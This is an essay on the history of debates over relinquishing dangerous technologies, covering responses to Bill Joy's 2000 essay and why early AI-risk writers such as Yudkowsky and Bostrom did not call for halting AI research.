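This argument assumes that the cures would come soon, that relinquishment would block them, and that the lives they saved would outweigh any added danger. The first assumption was speculative in 2000. The second depends on what people would give up, and Joy's essay did not ask them to abandon whole fields.

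In reply to the third argument, Joy said that nobody should pursue near immortality without considering "the commensurate increase in the risk of extinction". Some rough arithmetic supports him if the delay is short. More than 50 million people died each year around 2000. If the cures would have prevented every death, and relinquishment delayed them by ten years, something like 500 million people would die because of the delay. Extinction would have killed the six billion people then alive, so lowering its probability by nine percentage points would save about 540 million lives in expectation, even without counting later generations.

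But Joy set no end date for relinquishment. If people gave up the cures for good, everyone alive in 2000 would die anyway, much as More said, though they would leave children and grandchildren behind. Someone who cares only about the people now living might reasonably side with More. Extinction would be a much greater loss to anyone who also cares whether there are people in the future.

### What More valued

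More thought that he and Joy disagreed about values as well as facts. He suspected that Joy valued "safety, stability, and caution above all", whereas he valued relief from humanity's old ills, challenge, and the drive to overcome human limits. Evidence could overturn his factual claims that agreement was impossible and that partial relinquishment would arm the worst people. But he added that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, "that would not make it the most ethical choice" for people who value the free search for knowledge and intellectual, emotional and spiritual progress.

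More called mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate" and appealed to Nietzsche, whom Joy had quoted on the dangers of trusting science. More argued that Joy had misunderstood Nietzsche, and that Nietzsche liked the danger in the search for truth. More then quoted a passage in which life itself would rather perish than stop overcoming itself.

A person can sensibly risk his own life for knowledge, as explorers do, but More's position is harder to defend for a whole species, because most of the people at risk would have no say and many would prefer to live. The search for knowledge also ends if everyone dies, so even someone who shares More's values should want some caution. More asks for it himself when he tells readers at the end to check their flight equipment before take-off. But because of his values, he would give up less for safety than Joy would.

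More would have opposed relinquishment even if it worked and even if nobody would have called him a Luddite, which helps explain why he did not call for a halt.

### High stakes and low odds

The March critique agreed that Joy was writing about the survival of humanity and perhaps of all life, but objected that he had hardly examined how likely the disasters were. The critic recalled a slogan about the millennium bug, "It's not the odds, it's the stakes." Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and people had feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, but the date passed with little trouble ten weeks before the critique. He admitted that the slogan had fooled him and concluded that "the odds are pretty important too".

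More made a similar point by comparing Joy to Pascal, who argued that belief in God was the best bet because it required little sacrifice and might win an infinite reward. More wrote that Joy "loads the dice" by exaggerating the benefits of relinquishment and ignoring its drawbacks. More was right that Joy barely discussed the drawbacks. But Pascal's argument works however small the probability is, because the reward is infinite, whereas Joy was citing estimates of 30 percent or more for a finite loss. An ordinary insurer would take those estimates seriously, so Joy's critics needed to show that they were far too high.

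In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Toth-Fejel (2000), an engineer who had once been depressed for months by the thought of gray goo, reported that it had turned out to be harder to design than anyone first imagined. Nobody had built a self-copying machine in the half century since the mathematician John von Neumann described one. The March critic agreed that an effective gray goo would be difficult to make, and thought that comparable technology could defeat it. Against Moravec's forecast that robots would outcompete people, he cited comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. But the principle shows only that people would still have something worth selling to the robots, not that they would earn enough to live on, which was Moravec's worry.

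The millennium bug is also an awkward example. John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, mentioned it the following month as a case in which society had prevented trouble through "planned, collective action". They saw the quiet New Year as the result of people taking a warning seriously, while the March critic took it as evidence that there had been almost no danger. The outcome alone cannot show which view is right, because programmers had spent years fixing the software beforehand.

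### Judging technologies in advance

Dertouzos, who directed the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejected the idea of choosing which technologies to give up. In MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), he argued that people can hardly ever tell where an invention will lead. In 1963 he and his colleagues built time-shared computers to spread the cost of a $2 million processor. The Pentagon's research agency built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to avoid buying expensive machines for its contractors. Both projects succeeded because they let people share information, which was not the purpose of either. Radar was developed for war and later used in air travel. Even with hindsight, Dertouzos wrote, nobody can say whether cars have been good or bad for society, "yet Joy wants us to make these judgments prospectively".

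Kurzweil, who often defended Joy's forecasts against sceptics, gave a good reply in the exchange with Dertouzos. One need not foresee every use of a technology, he wrote, to see the danger in letting every college biotechnology laboratory create self-copying germs. Judging that something could kill millions is much easier than judging whether it will be good on balance. Ignorance about the future also counts against the optimists. If nobody can predict where research will lead, More had no grounds for being so confident that it would cure ageing.

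Dertouzos advised people to wait for evidence that the dangers were more than imaginary before giving up a technology, and to be "ready to stop, when danger is imminent". This requires them to recognise the danger in time, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that they are so bad at foresight. It also requires the danger to approach slowly, but Joy had warned that the breakthrough to uncontrolled self-replication might come suddenly, without a last step as large and visible as the first atomic test.

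In his answer to Kurzweil, Dertouzos compared technology to an axe, which can be used to build a house or cut off a head. He thought the ratio of good to evil uses would stay roughly constant, because the ratio of good to evil people does. But Joy feared that each evil person would be able to do far more harm, which could happen even if the ratio stayed constant.

The physicist Freeman Dyson also debated Joy, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Weapons and Hope* summarises his case. Dyson accepted the dangers but thought that Joy should have weighed the benefits too, and that people should deal with dangers as they emerge. He quoted John Milton, who opposed the licensing of printing in 1644 because he thought the benefits of printing were too great to lose and the authorities could deal with its misuse later. But nobody can recall a plague the way a censor can seize a published book.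 Dyson's better example was that biologists had examined the risks of new genetic knowledge and given up some uses of it without holding back the science. But this example shows that experts can sometimes judge dangers in advance, which Dertouzos had denied.

Dertouzos thought nobody knew whether machines would become intelligent. He wrote that faster chips would not make machines smarter, any more than moving their arms faster makes people brighter, and he saw no technology on the horizon that would lead to intelligence. This was a reasonable criticism of Joy but a poor reason to ignore the possibility of machine intelligence, and machines have since become far more capable than Dertouzos had reason to expect.

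### The brakes Joy left out

Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, thought that Joy, like the keenest supporters of these technologies, had looked at what a technology could do and forgotten the society around it. In 1940 the Caltech physicist R. M. Langer had promised nuclear power for every house and car. In 1974 experts still predicted that the United States would have 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it ended up with about 100. Protesters, regulators, treaties, worried neighbours and competing energy companies had slowed nuclear power "to a crawl", along with technical problems that Langer had dismissed as details.

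In their longer reply, Brown and Duguid gave the example of StarLink, a genetically engineered corn that had turned up where it was not supposed to be. Its maker, Aventis, had earned less than $1 million by licensing it and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with the contamination. Losses like these give other companies a strong commercial reason to be careful, without a ban on the underlying knowledge.

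Brown and Duguid also doubted that self-copying things would spread as easily as Joy feared, because any organism or machine depends on its surroundings for food, energy and protection. An invasive seaweed was spreading off California and France because it had found a niche without predators. An artificial replicator, however, would at first need a carefully controlled environment, which people could change to stop it. They complained that futurologists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as though every step after the first were trivial. They were more dismissive about robots, writing that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the language and learning of a five-year-old child, a claim that has aged badly.

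The slowdown in nuclear power is also an imperfect precedent for relinquishing Joy's technologies. Reactors are few, large and expensive, so protesters and regulators can easily find them. Public opposition to nuclear power grew after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but if the first serious accident with an engineered virus killed a large part of humanity, it would be too late for society to learn from it.

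Brown and Duguid thought society's safety depended partly on how people responded to warnings. They said Malthus and H. G. Wells had made "self-unfulfilling prophecies", predictions of disaster that helped to prevent it by alarming people. They placed Joy in the same company and wanted radically new institutions to respond to his warning. Their reply supports a public campaign more than any other, because its examples of brakes on technology include boycotts, lawsuits and street protests. Many others used "Luddite" as an insult, but Brown and Duguid did not think Joy was one. They wrote that it is "easy-and usual" to cast pessimists about technology as Luddites, but that Einstein and Oppenheimer, who gave early warnings about nuclear technology, were not Luddites either.

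### Fine-grained relinquishment

In his article *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil distinguished three levels of relinquishment and accepted the narrowest. Kaczynski wanted people to give up all technology. Joy, as Kurzweil read him, wanted them to give up whole fields such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil thought this impossible because nanotechnology was the result of thousands of separate efforts to make things smaller. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, which meant giving up particular dangerous designs or practices while the field as a whole continued. He wrote that he and Joy agreed that technology should progress and that people should worry about its dark side, but disagreed about how specific relinquishment should be.

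His examples came from nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute had proposed that researchers not build machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. Another rule would forbid machines that carry their own instructions for self-copying. In Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", each machine would have to get those instructions from a secure central server, so an escaped machine could not multiply. More also mentions Drexler's suggestion of making machines depend on an ingredient that is rare in nature.

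Rules like these have few drawbacks, because researchers can still do nearly everything they want. They also keep careful people in the field, which avoids most of the shift of power that More feared. With the same invented figures as before, a rule that removed only 10 percent of the danger, with no delay and no shift of power, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 18 percent and raise the expected value to 82. That is slightly better than a broad relinquishment that removes 30 percent of the danger but makes the remaining danger 20 percent worse.

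The rules would not stop a terrorist, as More pointed out in his Extropy Institute essay. Less cautious or less benevolent developers would refuse even fine-grained limits. Kurzweil's safeguards therefore work mainly against accidents, and he relied on police and defences against deliberate misuse. He also acknowledged that the broadcast architecture is impossible in ordinary biology, where every cell carries its own instructions.

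It can be hard to decide exactly what to relinquish. The agreement on mirror bacteria is fine-grained, since chemists can go on making mirror-image proteins, which may be useful as medicines. But according to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), some scientists would also rule out making mirror ribosomes, the machinery for making such proteins, because they are a step towards a living mirror cell.

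Kurzweil drew no such line for AI. He asked who could count on robots more intelligent than people to stay friendly, but all his examples of what to give up concerned nanotechnology. Anyone in 2000 who feared AI and wanted something narrower than Joy's proposal would have had to invent it. Kurzweil (2023) explained in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* why he had not signed an open letter calling for a pause. He wrote that its criterion was too vague, that those who paused might fall far behind those who did not, and that medicine, education and energy had much to gain from AI. He wanted to deal with the signers' concerns "in a more tailored way", but did not say how.

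Kurzweil was much more definite about viruses. In October 2005 scientists announced that they had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918, and the American health department put its full genome in GenBank, a public database. Kurzweil immediately called for the genome to be removed, as KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'* (2005) reported on 9 October. Eight days later he and Joy made the case together in the New York Times.

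In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called publishing the genome "extremely foolish". They wrote that no responsible scientist would publish a precise design for an atomic bomb, and that publishing the genome was worse. A bomb-maker needs plutonium or enriched uranium, but someone with the genome could modify an ordinary flu virus by adding the eight published genes. An atomic bomb in a city might kill a million people, whereas a highly contagious virus might kill tens or hundreds of millions. The journal *Science* had agreed to print the research only if the full sequence was published, although its editors acknowledged the concern about terrorists.

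Supporters of publication said the genome would help scientists around the world detect and resist future pandemics. Kurzweil and Joy thought researchers could get most of this benefit by publishing particular findings, such as a mutation that might partly explain why the virus was so deadly, and sharing the complete sequence only with colleagues who gave suitable security assurances. They wanted scientific organisations to agree internationally on limits to such publications. They also called for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against viruses, a call that Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil & Joy protest risky (natural) nanomachine recipe publication* repeated for nanotechnologists.

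Kurzweil was now asking scientists to withhold knowledge, as Joy had in 2000, and Joy was asking for the defences he had once thought would come too late. They could agree because they were discussing something specific, eight genes and a database, and could say exactly what people would lose if these were kept private. By then the genome had been public for more than a week, and they admitted that asking anyone to take it back was "a bit like trying to gather the horses back into the barn".

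## Why early AI risk thinkers did not call for a halt

From the early 2000s Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued that a badly designed AI could kill everyone, yet between 2000 and 2015 neither called for AI research to stop, even temporarily. There are four obvious explanations. They may have thought a halt was impossible, or they may have wanted the technology. They may have feared that a frightened public would bring in bad laws or start a race among careless developers. Or they may have been afraid of looking like Luddites, or even like Kaczynski.

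### What each explanation predicts

Each explanation predicts that they would have written different things.

| Why they did not call for a halt | What they should have written |
|---|---|
| A halt was impossible | Arguments about enforcement and cheating, with support for slowing AI wherever that looked practicable |
| They wanted the technology | Plans to build it, reasons for having it early, and objections even to a halt that worked |
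| Public alarm would do harm | Advice to avoid publicity, and predictions of bad laws or a race |
| They feared looking like Luddites | Denials of being Luddites, more sympathy for a halt among friends than in public, and distance from Joy |

An argument that a ban would fail is weak evidence of a writer's motives, because someone who longed for AI, or who was ashamed of agreeing with Joy, could also have made it. A writer reveals more by giving reasons for having AI soon, or by explaining what he would do if people could control it.

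Fear of looking like a Luddite is the hardest explanation to test, because people who keep quiet out of fear leave no written record of it. But Yudkowsky wrote a great deal to mailing lists whose members mostly shared his outlook, and if he had secretly wanted a halt, he might have let it slip there. As of 2015, the closest thing to written evidence for this explanation was Russell and Tegmark's ambiguous reply to the Luddite Award.

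### "Quietly and unobtrusively"

On 29 August 2000, a month after founding the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky replied to a message on the extropians' mailing list with the subject line "Dystopian Fearmongers Strike Again". Another member had recommended an article about neo-Luddites from the magazine Reason. The article covered the Turning Point Project, a group that opposed genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI, the same three fields that worried Joy. Yudkowsky thought it was the first anti-technology organisation to target the Singularity specifically.

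Yudkowsky was unsure what this implied. Perhaps technologists "should try to create the future quietly and unobtrusively", or perhaps they could make all the noise they wanted, "since the Luddites already know about us". By "us" he meant the technologists, and he was wondering whether to build AI quietly to avoid the Luddites' attention. Out of context, the first phrase could be misread as coming from a man hiding an unpopular fear of AI. But the message contains no warnings about AI that he might have worried would make him sound like a Luddite.

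Yudkowsky was not very worried about the group either. He did not think it would have a decisive influence, and he doubted that Congress or the public would react strongly to nanotechnology or AI until someone had sold an application or at least demonstrated one in a laboratory. He added that he could be wrong, and asked where the group got its money. The message is better evidence that he wanted the work to go ahead than that he feared public opposition to it, for which it is only slight evidence. He may also have had physical danger in mind, since Kaczynski had attacked computer scientists, but he did not mention it.

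Yudkowsky had thought about secrecy ten weeks before Joy's essay came out, so the essay cannot have given him the idea of keeping quiet. *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a message he sent on New Year's Day to announce his plan for the Singularity, gave 2010 as the target date if work started soon. Two days later another member congratulated him and quoted his sentence "Keeping the Singularity quiet might prove a challenge". Yudkowsky replied only to correct a slip in the wording. The sentence concerned a late stage of the plan, when the builders would already have advice from a mind smarter than their own.

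Some extropians worried about losing to the Luddites rather than being taken for them. In September, in the discussion that Yudkowsky had joined, Greg Burch complained that the opponents of science were much better organised than its supporters. He wrote that Kurzweil and Moravec were increasingly "preaching to the choir", while Joy and Jeremy Rifkin, a critic of biotechnology, reached a far wider audience. He feared a backlash that would delay the technologies the list expected, and he wanted supporters to organise and raise money. A member called Molloy answered that well-funded Luddites "perennially prevail over science and reason", though he had doubts about the backlash.

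### Yudkowsky's answer to Joy

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) explains how he thought people could build a benevolent machine, and ends with a policy chapter that names Joy and rejects relinquishment. He called AI and nanotechnology "catalytic" technologies, meaning that their opponents would have to prevent anyone from developing them even once. Opponents of cloning had an easier task, because they only needed it to stay rare and expensive.

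Joy repeatedly wrote that "we" must relinquish these technologies, and Yudkowsky objected that no such "we" existed. He argued that if humanity were united enough to give up AI, it could more easily end world hunger. Even if the United States and most other countries banned AI, computers would keep getting faster, bringing AI within reach of countries that had not joined the ban, then of small factions, then of "a lone hacker in a basement". He said that anyone who claimed to be able to stop progress in computer chips should first get the whole world to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. He concluded that relinquishment was "implausible to the point of impossibility".

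So far this is close to More's and Kurzweil's objection that only careful people would stop, but Yudkowsky added an argument about timing. Nobody knew how much computing power an AI would need, but he expected cleverer researchers to need less. As computers improved, building an AI would take less talent. Making one friendly would not get easier in the same way, because that depended on understanding rather than speed. The first people able to build an AI would be exceptionally gifted and, he hoped, would also understand how to make it safe. If the work were delayed, mediocre researchers would be able to do it, and eventually someone might create an AI by accident. He therefore thought it best to build a Friendly AI soon after computers became fast enough.

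This argument has several weak points. People who are brilliant at building AI may not be good at making it safe, or may not care. A delay also gives researchers time to work out how to make AI safe and to teach others. Yudkowsky assumed that the talent needed to *invent* a theory of Friendliness would stay the same, but once somebody had invented one, less gifted people would only have to apply it. Finally, the argument depends on how people build AI, and in practice the most capable systems have come from a few companies with enormous computing power, not from a lone hacker.

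The book contains plenty of evidence that he wanted the technology. He argued that AI should come before nanotechnology, because a friendly AI would help people handle nanotechnology safely, while safe nanotechnology would do less to make AI safe. A friendly AI might work enthusiastically on defences and refuse to design weapons. Beyond that, he hoped for a world without involuntary pain or death, "life without bound, without end". He also thought safety would take relatively little work, and expected even a project rushing towards the Singularity to spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on its friendliness. For someone with these hopes and expectations, a halt would have meant giving up a great deal for a modest benefit. His advice on influencing technology was to "pick the technology you like, then try to accelerate it".

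Yudkowsky also feared public alarm. He wrote that public hostility to AI would most likely come from "a technophobic panic reaction", which would make politicians more likely to adopt unworkable policies. He expected Congress to demand something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, permanently built into the machine, an approach he thought was fundamentally mistaken. He also thought inspectors could not check the features that mattered. He compared a law requiring Friendly AI to one requiring modular code, because a programmer who didn't understand modularity would write code that only looked modular. He preferred informal pressure from people able to judge a project's progress. He thought an outright government ban on AI would hurt academic work on Friendliness most and give the lead to countries or groups that cared less about it.

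In the same discussion, he wrote that public disapproval of AI would probably cause people to hear less about Friendly AI, because they would see it as "tarred with the same brush". This is the closest he came in the chapter to worrying about his reputation, and his concern was being taken for an ordinary AI developer, not a Luddite. He mentioned the Luddites in a footnote, predicting that they would "scream their heads off" when machines acquire a conscience.

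He thought badly of the people who wanted relinquishment. He attributed their position to an emotional flinch from danger and a need to do something, even the wrong thing, and he found some of their tactics unethical and likely to promote "blind hatred". But he added that advocating relinquishment did not require such tactics, and that it would be unfair to imply that it did. He never mentions Kaczynski in the chapter, although that would have been an easy way to attack Joy. The year before, More had not used Kaczynski against Joy either.

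### Two people who asked him

In the spring of 2001 Eugene Leitl, writing from a Munich university address, asked Yudkowsky to wait and told him that Joy was "right on the money". Leitl expected powerful machines with purposes of their own, and asked whether the people who wanted to build them habitually let their children play Russian roulette. "Relinquishment, shmerlinquishment," he wrote, "just hold the horses until we're ready." This request for a conditional pause is closer to the demands of recent campaigners than anything in Joy's essay.

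Yudkowsky answered on 30 April with a hypothetical example. In his example, going ahead carefully carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. Attempting relinquishment has a 1 percent chance of removing all risk and a 99 percent chance of failing, which would leave a 60 percent risk because rogue factions would have built the technology in secret. The attempt therefore carries a total risk of 59.4 percent, about three times as high. Yudkowsky thought Joy preferred relinquishment anyway because Joy could not accept any risk as necessary.

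The calculation is correct, but the figures are invented and determine the answer. If *p* is the chance that the attempt works, and *r* is the risk when it fails, then stopping is safer whenever

(1 − *p*) × *r* < 20%

With Yudkowsky's *r* of 60 percent, the attempt must have more than a two in three chance of success. If a failed attempt raised the risk only from 20 to 25 percent, any chance above one in five would be enough. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much harm a failed attempt would do. Yudkowsky, who had explained in detail why slowing down would increase risk, told Leitl to explain in as much detail why it would reduce risk, and linked to his policy chapter.

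Leitl had sided with Joy in front of other readers, apparently under his own name. Yudkowsky was sharp with him and called his attitude an "allergy", but did not call him a Luddite or suggest that agreeing with Joy was embarrassing. So at least one member could say he wanted to slow AI down and be answered with an argument, but a single exchange cannot show how such groups usually treated people with that view.

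In May 2003 Bill Hibbard, who also wrote about safe AI, argued that companies would build AIs that valued profit and governments would build AIs that valued military and political power. He thought only "a strong public movement driving government regulation" could force them to protect everyone's interests. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development, and compared its job to regulating cars, household chemicals and pollution. Hibbard was not calling for a halt, but he was asking for a public campaign of the kind that the early writers on AI risk did not start.

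Yudkowsky had technical reasons for refusing to call for a halt. He thought the main danger was that people would destroy the world by accident, not that selfish people would succeed in making AI serve them. An official could not tell from a design whether the machine's morality worked. Yudkowsky could not yet write guidelines that would keep a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written them. He also thought nobody could force Friendly AI on a developer who opposed it: "No way. Not a chance." He conceded that AIs might instead enter society gradually, with effects that officials could understand and voters could dispute. He might treat such AIs as a matter of ordinary politics, but they were not the ones he worried about.

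He did not object anywhere in this long reply that a public movement would make its supporters look like Luddites, though it was the obvious place to do so. He might have kept an embarrassing reason out of messages to two mailing lists, but he was frank about other embarrassing things. He admitted that his theory of Friendliness was incomplete and agreed that this was "alarming". That should have made him less confident that the builders of the first AI would know how to make it safe, and so more interested in delay, but he wrote only that he was working to fix the problem.

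### Bostrom and the order of inventions

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, reached a similar position with much less scorn for the other side. He defined an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He thought it misguided to put the total chance of such a disaster below 25 percent. He roughly ranked the ways humanity could suddenly die out, placing badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in.

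Bostrom thought that a technology with large commercial potential probably could not be stopped. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since a few violations do limited harm, but a single self-copying machine could be fatal. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies.

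Suppose that someone will be able to build destructive nanomachines in twenty years, and that a reliable defence against them will take twenty-five. For five years there will be no reliable defence. If extra funding brings the defence forward by three years, and secrecy and regulation delay the weapon by three, the weapon still arrives, but in year 23, a year after the defence. In biotechnology, Bostrom wanted more research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and he wanted biological weapons delayed as long as possible. Joy later invested his firm's money in several of the same defences.

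When Bostrom applied the idea to AI, he concluded that people should hurry to build superintelligence. It could advise governments and shorten the dangerous period between nanotechnological weapons and defences. He thought its own dangers were ones that "we will have to face at some point no matter what", so delaying them would gain little. But he thought nanotechnology might need to come first if it was important to reach superintelligence through uploading, which means copying a human brain into a computer, and not through AI. The general argument is weak where it assumes that the dangers of AI stay the same however long people prepare. Bostrom's own plan for nanotechnology assumes the opposite, since holding back a weapon is useful only if people use the extra time to prepare.

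His definition of existential risk also reflects a preference for technology. Under it, humanity suffers an existential disaster if it survives but never develops an advanced technological civilisation, an outcome he called "technological arrest". A complete and permanent halt to technology would therefore be an existential disaster even if nobody died, but a twenty-year halt would not.

Bostrom did not share Yudkowsky's fear of public attention. He wanted to raise public awareness to allow a constructive political debate, and he complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks. There is also little sign that he worried about being associated with relinquishment. He thanked Joy by name for discussions. This was not very daring, because Joy was famous and respected, but someone worried about the association could easily have left him out.

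He also thought that if a country insisted on developing dangerous nanotechnology without adequate controls, and every attempt at persuasion failed, other countries should use "force or the threat of force" to make it accept regulation. He suggested compensating its people afterwards. This proposal was more shocking than a ban. He may still have feared being linked to Kaczynski, since readers judge military action by states differently from one man's bombings, but he is very unlikely to have published the proposal if his main concern was to appear moderate.

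### Relinquishment under another name?

Bostrom's proposal includes slowing down dangerous technologies, which for biological weapons is nearly the same as relinquishment. He wanted to delay them "as much as possible", and a delay that never ended would be indistinguishable from Joy's policy. His objection to spreading knowledge also resembled Joy's. He was disturbed that Australian scientists had quickly published their accidental creation of a mousepox virus that killed all the mice it infected.

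Relinquishment fails if one developer breaks it, whereas differential development can do some good even if everyone eventually gets the technology, because each extra year helps the defenders. It also ends when the protection is ready, while Joy set no end point for relinquishment. These differences make differential development easier to defend against More's objection that universal agreement is impossible, but it is still difficult to slow down anyone who does not want to slow down.

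On AI, Bostrom's advice in 2002 was close to the opposite of Joy's. But the same principle can support a pause if it is applied within AI, with knowledge of how to make AI safe as the protective technology. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2015 survey of proposals, quotes a definition of "differential intellectual progress" under which progress on AI safety should outpace progress on AI capabilities, so that the first superhuman AI is safe. If safety research is slow, other AI research has to wait for it, and if safety research stalls, the wait becomes a moratorium. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss the idea under regulation, not relinquishment, and suggest that review boards or government funding could implement it.

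No document shows that Bostrom chose a neutral phrase to avoid "relinquishment", the word that had brought Joy so much abuse. His proposal did differ from Joy's, and it would have been absurd to call the part about AI relinquishment.

### Everyone, a majority or a few

Yudkowsky (2008) returned to the subject in a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The draft, Yudkowsky (2006), is dated 31 August 2006. By then, the Singularity Institute had turned towards managing the risks of AI. Yudkowsky no longer discussed the psychology of people who wanted to stop AI, and instead classified strategies by how many people had to cooperate.

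Some strategies need everyone to cooperate, because a single person or small group can wreck them. Yudkowsky considered these unworkable and included halting a technology among them. Others need a majority, for instance of voters, legislators or countries. He put slowing a technology down in this group and thought it difficult but not always hopeless. The rest need only a few people with enough talent and money for a particular task, and speeding up a good technology is usually one of these. He argued that raising a hundred million dollars is hard but much easier than changing world politics.

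He also wrote that a campaign for a majority is sometimes workable "if you have decades in which to do your work", since supporters must build a movement from nothing, make it a recognised force in public policy and then defeat their opponents. He warned that history books record the few movements that succeed and omit the many that fail, and that people should not begin such a campaign unless they were prepared to give their whole lives to it.

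These reasons concern cost and feasibility, and they apply to any cause, even a respectable one. Yudkowsky did not add that campaigners against AI would have an image problem, though a list of the obstacles facing a public movement would have been a natural place to mention it if it had been his main worry.

His classification is less firm than it looks, however. Halting AI requires everyone's cooperation only if one person or a small group can build a dangerous AI. If it takes rare chips and huge data centres, the cooperation of the governments of the countries that have them may be enough. In 2006 it was still unclear which was true, and Yudkowsky relied on his belief that a clever design could make up for a lack of computing power. The warning about decades was also partly self-fulfilling, since a movement founded when he wrote the draft would have had about seventeen years of practice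 by 2023.

Yudkowsky still wanted a few people to build a Friendly AI first. He feared that the first AI to pass some threshold, such as the ability to improve itself rapidly, might determine whether the future went well or badly. If so, persuading most developers to behave well would not be enough. He remarks in the chapter that one analogy suggests only one defence against a hostile AI, which is "not to build it in the first place, which is also excellent advice". That advice was about hostile AI, and he was recommending that developers get Friendly AI right, not that they give up.

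### A survey of the proposals

By 2013 there were enough proposals for a survey. In July of that year, Sotala (2013) announced the first version, written with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that matches or exceeds people in a wide range of tasks. The journal version lists Sotala's affiliation as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, so the survey shows what someone close to Yudkowsky could publish.

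Sotala and Yampolskiy found that "most writers reject proposals for broad relinquishment", but they named several people who had supported or at least considered it. The environmental writer Bill McKibben thought that AGI research should stop, and pointed out that China had given up ocean voyages in the 1400s and Japan firearms in the 1600s. Other writers had considered banning AGI until society found a way to reconcile the values of people and robots. Anthony Berglas wanted to outlaw more powerful computers and destroy existing processors. His proposal is closer to what the original Luddites did than anything Joy proposed, but Sotala and Yampolskiy described it without using the word "Luddite".

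They answered McKibben that China now has a navy and that Japan, after a long period without firearms, fought in the Second World War. Western countries had abandoned the insecticide DDT and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but both had reasonable substitutes, and AGI probably had none. They knew of no case in which people had successfully given up a general-purpose technology "for good", and saw no theoretical reason to expect one in future, so they did not consider relinquishment viable. This is a reasonable argument against a permanent ban, but it has little bearing on a temporary one. Japan's long period without firearms would encourage someone who wanted an extra century to make AI safe.

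Sotala and Yampolskiy report in a footnote that Berglas, who had wanted to smash processors, had since changed his mind. He no longer believed that anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI, but he had not become ashamed of the idea. Gwern Branwen also treated a halt as a practical question, and was more hopeful because advanced chips come from a small number of expensive factories that governments can easily find.

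The survey departs from Yudkowsky's earlier view on regulation. Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected relinquishment but were "generally supportive" of regulation, which they listed among the most promising medium-term responses. The most detailed plan they described was an international treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether there was reasonable concern about a line of research. If there was, member states would have to regulate the research or temporarily prohibit it.

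Sotala and Yampolskiy also had many doubts about regulation. Most academics did not regard AGI as a serious threat, so governments were unlikely to act soon. Nobody could draw a clear line between AGI and ordinary AI. If one country held back, others might have more reason to go ahead, and a race between countries would be among the worst outcomes. Rules would probably fail if AI developers privately thought the danger exaggerated. Sotala and Yampolskiy did not add that developers will not listen to people they regard as Luddites, though it would have been natural to do so. Their discussion of relinquishment mentions neither Luddites nor Kaczynski. The only violence it mentions is Samuel Butler's call for "war to the death" against machines and a forecast by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis that people will fight a war over whether to build AGI.

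Public warnings were also an accepted option by this time. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, an introduction to strategy for readers of the discussion site LessWrong, listed raising awareness of safety concerns as a possible action, along with forming a team to build Friendly AI, differential technological development and methods of confining an AI.

### What the writers left unsaid

None of these writers admits in these texts to wanting a halt but being afraid to say so. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's writings give strong evidence that they thought a halt was impossible and wanted the technology. These two reasons supported each other. A failed attempt at a halt looked especially harmful to someone who hoped that careful people would build AI first, and a writer who believed that somebody would build AI anyway had more reason to want to be that person. Fear of public alarm mattered to Yudkowsky in 2001,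 while Bostrom called for more public discussion.

The most direct evidence that people around Yudkowsky worried about what they might be associated with comes from a debate about violence, not about a legal halt. In late 2012 LessWrong, which Yudkowsky had founded, considered a rule against posts that advocated or asked about violence towards identifiable people. In the debate, *new censorship against hypothetical violence*, one participant wrote that such talk was "not something you'd want associated with" the site. This shows that some people in this circle were thinking about outsiders' associations by then, though any public forum might adopt such a rule, and a person can support it while campaigning for a treaty.

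By 2022, some people who worried about AI were saying that slowing it down had long sounded to them like Luddism or terrorism. These later recollections need more caution, because people who now favour a pause have reasons to explain why they did not ask for one earlier. Even if the recollections are accurate, they cannot show what Yudkowsky or Bostrom was thinking twenty years before.

A later debate, *relitigating the race to build friendly ai*, was about whether the early attempt to build Friendly AI had been a mistake. One participant saw a strong case that publicising the danger had done harm by making AI arrive sooner, but had also done good by helping to create the field of AI alignment. Another had recommended "putting more resources into highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI" in 2004, as the first participant reminded them. They also discussed a proposal to produce more geniuses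 by cloning or embryo selection, so that cleverer people could deal with the problem. Recommending the cloning of geniuses risked at least as much ridicule as asking for a pause.

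## How slowing AI came to suggest Luddism or terrorism

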